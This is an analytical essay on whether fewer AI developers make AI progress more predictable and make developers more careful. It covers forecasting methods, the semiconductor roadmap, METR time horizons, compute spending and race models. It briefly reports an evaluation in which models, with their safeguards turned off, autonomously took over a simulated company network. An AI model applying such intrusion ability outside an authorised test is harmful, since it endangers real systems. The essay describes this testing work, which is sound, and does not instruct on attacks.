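Gabaix used the formula to explain why economies fluctuate. If the United States had a million equal firms, each with a spread of 12 percent, their surprises would move national output by only 0.012 percent a year. But real firms are very unequal, and the sales of the 100 largest equal 29 percent of American output. With actual firm sizes, and an allowance for how hiring and investment amplify each surprise, the formula gives about 1.7 percent, which is roughly the actual fluctuation in output. Gabaix found that surprises at the 100 largest firms explained about a third of the variation in American growth. In Finland in 2000, Nokia alone accounted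 for 1.6 percentage points of growth.

A merged firm may be steadier than the firms it replaced, because it has more products and projects. If a large firm's parts were fully independent, its spread would fall with the square root of its size, and mergers would not change the spread of the total. Gabaix cites an estimate that the spread falls only with about the sixth root of size, and thinks even this may overstate how much size reduces it. At that rate, merging ten equal firms into one would roughly double the spread of the total, from 9.5 percent to about 20 percent. If size had no effect, the spread would rise to 30 percent.

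Shared shocks are a bigger problem for applying the formula to AI. Gabaix found almost no correlation between the growth rates of the 100 largest American firms, but those firms work in many different industries. AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and depend on the same investors. A chip shortage would hit all of them. When shocks are shared, ten developers are not much steadier than three, as the last column of the table shows.

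### The best of several attempts

People who forecast AI progress usually want to know what the best system will be able to do, and a total is a poor guide to that. A better model treats each developer's result in a given year as a random draw and takes the highest. Suppose the draws are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that the best of n results is below x is then the chance that a single result is below x, raised to the power n.

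| Number of developers | Average of the best result | Spread of the best result | Chance that the best result exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 21% |

Suppose developers' results are independent and normally distributed around the same average, with a standard deviation of two months of progress. The best of ten results would then be about three months ahead of that average, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 months. One developer's failed training run sets back the frontier if nobody else is working on it, but matters little if nine others are. Each developer has a one in two chance of doing worse than average, so the chance that all ten do is one in 1,024.

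More developers therefore make the frontier higher and steadier. If a result of 2 stands for some dangerous ability, the last column shows that ten developers are about nine times as likely as one to produce it in a given year. Forecasters would be surprised less often, but regulators would have to deal with the danger sooner.

As with averaging, shared chips, staff and methods weaken the effect. If factors common to all the developers account for half of the variance in each result, the best of three averages 0.60 with a spread of 0.88, and the best of ten averages 1.09 with a spread of 0.82. A large company can also run several research teams and pick the best result, so a merger of three developers does not necessarily reduce three attempts to one. The merged company's teams would probably make more similar choices than three rivals would, because they share managers and a budget.

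The steadying effect also depends on the bell curve, which makes enormous successes very rare. If results instead follow an exponential distribution, with the same spread of 1 but more frequent large successes, the spread of the best result rises from 1.17 with three developers to 1.24 with ten. In a field where progress comes mostly from rare breakthroughs, more developers would make the frontier higher but less steady. Nobody knows which distribution describes AI research better.

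### Moore's law and the chip roadmap

Firms can plan their results. The best-known example is the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later headed Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. This prediction became known as Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years.

Chipmakers could not print smaller circuits until other companies had developed the printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and measuring equipment. New printing machines took years to design, so their makers had to start work long before any chipmaker placed an order. With a shared schedule, each company knew what the others would need and when, so they could plan to be ready at the same time.

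Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe how American companies drew up that schedule in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Both worked at SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers. In 1987 and 1988, about 20 planners from companies such as IBM, Intel, Motorola and AT&T held the first workshops. In November 1992, the industry's trade association gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government for three days in Texas, with Moore as chairman. Eleven working groups each covered one part of chipmaking, such as printing circuits or packaging finished chips. Each group circulated a draft before the meeting, revised it, and then checked it against the other groups' drafts until they were all consistent.

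The resulting roadmap set targets for 15 years. The smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, while the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon would fall from $4.00 to $3.50. The roadmap allotted 35 percent of that cost to printing circuits. The association gave the roadmap away worldwide, and many organisations used it to plan their own development and investment.

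Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 update, which assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this but could not agree on how much slower progress would be, so the organisers kept the old rate. Like Grosch's law, Moore's law may therefore have held partly because the industry planned around it.

The roadmap was better at predicting what chips would be like than how companies would make them. In 1987 and 1988, planners listed X-rays among the ways to print features of 0.35 micrometres and did not plan to extend the existing optical method to that size. SEMATECH had equipment working at 0.35 micrometres by the end of 1993, as planned, but the industry did not settle on a method until 1994, when it chose the older optical one.

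From 1998 to 2015, experts from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced an international version of the semiconductor roadmap, according to *What is the IRDS?*, a history by IEEE, the engineering association that sponsors the roadmap's successor. Towards the end of that period, progress became harder to keep on schedule. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had pushed its next generation of transistors back from 2016 to late 2017 and decided to leave more time between later generations. According to HPCwire, the last international roadmap projected that shrinking transistors further would stop being economical in 2021. domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016), citing the journal Nature, reported that the successor would be the first roadmap not based on Moore's law.

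Cost was a large part of the reason. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* cites an estimate that a plant for the most advanced processors cost about $7 billion and could cost more than $16 billion within a few generations. Intel's revenue grew by only 2 percent between 2011 and 2015.

The chip industry does not show that concentration makes progress more predictable, although people often cite it as a case of firms making progress predictable by planning it. The industry's roadmap worked while there were many firms and stopped working when there were few. Communications of the ACM counted four major chip manufacturers, down from nearly two dozen two decades earlier. Rising costs probably caused both the consolidation and the missed schedule, so consolidation may not have done any harm by itself, but it clearly did not preserve the schedule. When Intel, which was slightly ahead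 of the others, ran late, the frontier ran late too, as the best-of-several model would suggest.

The sources of invention in computing and communications also became less concentrated in nearly every area between 1976 and 2010, according to patent data in Ozcan and Greenstein (2016). A book by an industry veteran, excerpted on SemiWiki, argues that unfettered competition made chip trends predictable. Competition gave each company a reason to keep up with the schedule, which showed how fast its rivals and suppliers expected to go. A company that fell behind would lose customers, so no one had to enforce the schedule.

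Moore's law held for a while after the roadmap ended. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extend past trends, describes a test that fitted Moore's law to processors sold up to 2014. The test's forecast ranges covered all the transistor counts from the next four years. The review does not rank industries by how many firms they had.

### Which technologies do simple trends forecast well?

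Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in a technology's record, they fitted each formula to the earlier years only, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The formulas included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles.

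Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts are similar because production tends to grow at a steady rate, so cumulative production doubles at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Forecast errors grow quickly with time. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

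Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain much of this with a simple model. Each year a technology's cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off, so next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

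(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the technology's typical yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets is the effect of new shocks piling up, and τ²/m is the effect of having misjudged the trend. With five years of data, a ten-year forecast typically misses by nearly eight yearly shocks. With 16 years of data it misses by a little over four. Real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next.

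Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies with falling costs. Technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks, and the speed of improvement accounts for 87 percent of the variation in shock size. The last column below shows the shock their fitted line predicts from speed alone. A shock of 0.10 is roughly 10 percent.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock | Shock predicted from speed |
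|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Transistors improved much more steadily than their pace of improvement would suggest, which fits the idea that planning helps. But the roadmap also covered memory chips, and their costs were no steadier than their pace of improvement would suggest. The data for both also begin well before the first roadmap.

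Among technologies that improve at similar speeds, the number of firms explains little of the difference in predictability, at least in these data. The link between speed and predictability also suggests that AI will be hard to forecast whoever builds it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given AI capability falls about 71 percent a year, faster than anything in the table. If the line relating speed to the size of shocks held at that rate, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the cost by about 2.6. This figure is speculative because it extends the line beyond the fastest technology Farmer and Lafond studied.

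### Solar panels and nuclear power

Solar panels and nuclear power started at about the same time, but their costs moved in opposite directions. The price of a solar panel fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, and since 1980 it has fallen by about 10 percent a year. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, and its typical yearly shock was 0.22, compared with 0.15 for solar panels. Farmer and Lafond dropped nuclear electricity from their forecasting test because its costs were not falling. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

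Many companies make huge numbers of solar panels, while nuclear plants are far fewer and each is a very large project. On this comparison, having many producers seems to make a technology more predictable. Averaging probably does help, since a delay at one nuclear plant affects that year's total much more than problems at one solar factory do.

Solar panels and nuclear plants differ in too many other ways for comparing them to be good evidence about concentration. Solar panels are small factory products that a company can improve with each batch, while a nuclear plant takes years to build, and new safety requirements can raise its cost partway through. A single company making all the world's solar panels might still have cut their cost steadily.

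Solar panels had many makers, but their price still rose for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive for all of them. The nuclear forecasts were too optimistic, but forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement and formulas for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how far costs would fall.

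### Does concentration reduce forecast errors?

A direct test would add each industry's HHI to the records that Farmer and Lafond used, then check whether forecasts were more accurate in concentrated industries than in less concentrated ones of similar age and speed of progress. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence concerns company profits.

*Product Market Competition and Analyst Forecasting Activity* (Butt, 2015) summarises a study of 37 countries from 1990 to 2008. Financial analysts forecast profits more accurately, and disagreed less, in more concentrated industries, as measured by HHI. After European governments opened their utilities to competition, forecasts of the utilities' profits became less accurate. *The impact of industry concentration on the market's ability to anticipate future earnings* (Haw, Hu and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern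 among investors in 38 economies. Haw, Hu and colleagues think the main reason is that firms with market power can pass bad shocks on to customers, which keeps profits steady. Investors can also learn more about one firm from its rivals' announcements when there are only a few rivals.

Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2014), in *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy*, found that managers in concentrated US industries published fewer profit forecasts and looked less far ahead, and that analysts rated their companies' disclosure lower. These companies also preferred to raise money privately, which requires less disclosure. They probably disclosed less to avoid helping competitors.

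Both effects could be real, since a firm can have steady profits and say little about its plans. But only the finding about disclosure carries over easily to technology. Market power steadies profits by letting a firm pass the cost of its mistakes on to customers, which does not make its next invention arrive on time. AT&T's profits were steady for decades, yet its executives badly misjudged the Picturephone. Secrecy does make a firm's technology harder for outsiders to forecast, even if its own staff can forecast it well.

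Even if concentrated industries are more predictable, concentration might not be the cause. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model an industry that begins with a rush of new firms, goes through a shakeout and ends with a few large survivors. Such an industry would be concentrated when it is old, and its technology might be easy to forecast then because it no longer changes much.

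Predictability may also cause concentration. When everyone can see where a technology is going, large firms can invest ahead of time and keep their lead. An unexpected change in direction lets newcomers compete, as makers of small computers did with IBM. Frontier AI became concentrated while its technology was still changing very fast, so the stability of older concentrated industries is a poor guide to how predictable it will be.

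## How well can outsiders forecast what a few AI developers will build?

Outsiders forecast the leading developers' computing power much better than what the developers will do with it. They have done fairly well at predicting scores on established tests a year ahead. They have done badly at predicting when a particular ability would arrive, and since early 2025 abilities have usually arrived sooner than they expected. Concentration makes computing power easier to forecast because a few companies' building plans are easy to follow, but those companies keep much of the other evidence private.

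### Extrapolating training compute

The simplest method starts from compute. A forecaster estimates how many operations went into the largest training runs of each year, fits a growth rate and extends it:

C = C₀ × gᵗ,

where C₀ is the largest run today, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years ahead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts g at about 5 since 2020. At that rate the largest run grows from 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁶ in one year and 1.25 × 10²⁸ in three. The forecaster then has to judge what a model trained with that much compute could do.

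Compute in leading training runs has risen about 10,000-fold at a fairly steady rate, but that rate may not last. Part of the growth came from longer runs, and Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

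It is getting harder to tell whether the trend still holds. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI had released that model in July 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives a record of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. Developers had probably done larger training runs without publishing their size.

### Capability indices

A capability index tracks results instead of inputs. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, is a poor basis for a long trend because models soon solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a method from school examinations. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

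score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, in almost a straight line. Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. Extending the older trend for two years would have predicted a gain of 12 points, but the actual gain was about 28. The trend changed because OpenAI had developed a new method in private, which outsiders could not have discovered by fitting the old trend more carefully.

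### How long a task can an AI complete?

The best-known forecasting measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, which has the form

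p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how quickly success falls off and h is the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, and the system itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and estimates the horizon's doubling time, which has kept shrinking. The first three figures below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last is from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

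| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Late 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

A forecaster who trusted the long-run average would therefore have fallen further behind each year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a miss. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below about 40. By March she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November update put the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks by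 then, but the result was near the top of her range with weeks left in the year. Two weeks after her forecast, METR (2026) published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would have implied about 32 hours by the end of the year.

Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. METR needs some tasks a model can't do to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest, according to Understanding AI. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis,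 but an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor is also not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

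The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which suits current training methods. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The trend can therefore be accurate for coding but still mislead someone forecasting when AI will run a research programme.

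Using horizons to predict the date of a larger event requires a further guess. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses them to predict when a developer would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new model impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

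### Forecasting panels

Another approach is to ask many people and take the middle answer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

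A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, tested how accurately a well-informed group could forecast AI progress over one year. Epoch AI compared the median answers of the 421 participants, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected fast progress, with results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
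| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The cybersecurity forecast missed by a lot, partly because some participants wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue figure was out of date when the survey began, but even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

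Panels of experts have fared worse in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the same panel's earlier answers fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent.

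In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18. That fits the idea that insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders, but company leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and they may have been lucky that progress sped up.

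Outsiders have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the pair predicted in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that estimate to 75 percent.

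Extrapolating a trend has sometimes beaten informed opinion. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) concedes that language models are now close to those forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI and skilled human forecasters statistically indistinguishable.

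### What outsiders can see a year ahead

Large developers and their suppliers have to spend money long before a model exists. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October 2026, gives these capital spending plans for the year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion |
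| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to $740 billion |

The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their spending will rise by up to 80 percent. The Next Web reported the same month that these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years.

Spending figures convert roughly into compute. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. If spending grows 1.8 times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, purchases of compute grow about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's count of chips sold gives 2.5 times a year, close to this rough estimate.

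Data centre construction lets outsiders forecast even further ahead. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site known today. It also reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

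Some of this visibility comes from the size of the projects and would remain if there were more developers, since a gigawatt of electricity demand is hard to hide. Concentration also gives outsiders fewer companies to follow, and the four in the table are publicly traded and publish accounts every quarter. If fifty developers each rented a modest number of chips, an outsider would have to estimate most of the total.

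Spending plans don't show who will use the chips or for what. In 2026 xAI rented a whole data centre site to Anthropic, though anyone watching xAI build its data centres would have expected it to train on them itself. A developer also divides its compute between serving customers, running experiments and training, and it can change that division in a day.

### What outsiders cannot see

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Products on sale gave outsiders no reason to expect these results, and OpenAI chose when they learned of the model's ability.

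Anthropic has a similar gap between the models its staff use and the ones it sells. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code its engineers produce and marks the date staff got Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic tests each new model on making training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

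METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on how much of developers' progress is hidden from the public. A METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

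The speed-up was easy to miss from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That reading does not hold once internal models are included. In early November, Epoch AI still described the public trend in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a straight line.

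*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more research work it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Improving methods takes both research work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much work, since √9 = 3. Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10, with great uncertainty, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

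In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Anthropic staff have since informally put the speed-up at about 12-fold. The models improved in between, so Redwood's doubt may have been right at the time, but nobody outside the company could check.

METR's report from inside one company changed forecasts within days and was the main reason a leading forecast moved a year earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that before 2029 AI would be able to replace a developer's entire human research staff. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the speed-up "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and said they all now thought AI was likely to reach that level in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

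Even that view was partial, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Similarly, METR had noted in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic's case that its risks were low relied substantially on internal tests and surveys.

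Disclosure has also fallen more generally. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the true fall may be smaller because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. Developers disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use the models. The simplest forecasting method relies most on training compute. Some new laws require developers to report more about their models, but mostly about safety.

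### The surprises of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best models scored under 1 percent. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Anyone forecasting the November score had to predict both eight months of progress and which setup would count.

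The UK AI Security Institute had a similar surprise with the simulated company networks it uses to test whether AI can break into computer systems. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both models took over its hardest network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute had turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra starting access. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help, and its median cost was $168.

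A forecast about problems that models must answer without writing out their reasoning went wrong even sooner. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had predicted that models' time horizon on such problems would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

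Sudden results like these can come from steady progress. Under the ECI formula, with an invented value of a = 0.5 and ability rising by 14 points a year, the score on a new benchmark climbs from 10 to 90 percent in less than eight months, as ability rises by about 9 points. A forecaster who overestimates the benchmark's difficulty by 7 points, or half a year's progress, will predict 50 percent on the day when models score 97. Before the climb starts, scores are close to zero and reveal almost nothing about the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest network were compatible with success in two months or in two years.

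This is why trends can be fairly predictable even when the arrival dates of particular abilities are not. The time horizon kept growing exponentially throughout 2026, and the number of chips grew about as fast as expected from spending. Release dates are even harder to predict, because they depend on a company's decisions as well as its technology. OpenAI, for example, dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model fell short in safety tests.

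### Would fewer developers make these errors smaller?

Concentration would probably improve forecasts of compute a little, since there would be fewer companies to follow, but these are already the best forecasts available. A change of plan at any one company would also matter more.

Forecasters misjudge when AI will gain an ability mostly because they don't know how hard the task is for AI. Having fewer developers would not fix that, and it could make the errors worse, since a failed training run delays frontier progress more when no rival is close behind.

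Having fewer developers could also widen the gap between the best public models and the best internal ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release models often, partly because customers leave for better ones, and each release gives outsiders a new model to measure. METR publishes time horizons only for public models. A company with no close rival could keep its best model internal for years, while outsiders kept measuring an older one.

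Competition also gives developers a reason to keep their methods secret, as Anthropic's explanation for its redactions shows, and a sole developer would have less of that reason. But it is doubtful that a sole developer would publish more, because American firms in concentrated industries disclose less than others, and a country's only developer would still have foreign competitors.

The clearest benefit of having few developers is that outside evaluators could study each one closely. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. At that pace, the same team would need about eight months to assess three developers and more than four years to assess twenty. METR already lacks the capacity to test every notable public model.

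Those visits depend on the companies' consent. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. If only three developers are at the frontier, losing access to one removes a third of the evidence.

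## Do fewer AI developers take more care?

In most models of technology races, developers take less care as their number grows. In one, however, two rivals are more reckless than ten, and in several, the value of a small lead affects their care at least as much as the number of rivals does. AI companies' behavior since 2025 gives the models some support, because two leading developers now have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. But OpenAI held back a model during a close race.

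### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out the model that much later work starts from, and a journal published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

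score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. An average team can overtake the most skilled one by dropping a few precautions when μ is 0.1, but it usually can't when μ is 10.

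Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that e and μ are both 1. With two teams, the equilibrium (where neither gains by changing its own choice) is a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005 and cancels the gain.

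With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs a team 0.002. It still adds a full point to the team's chance of winning. The teams therefore keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. In general, with n teams,

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

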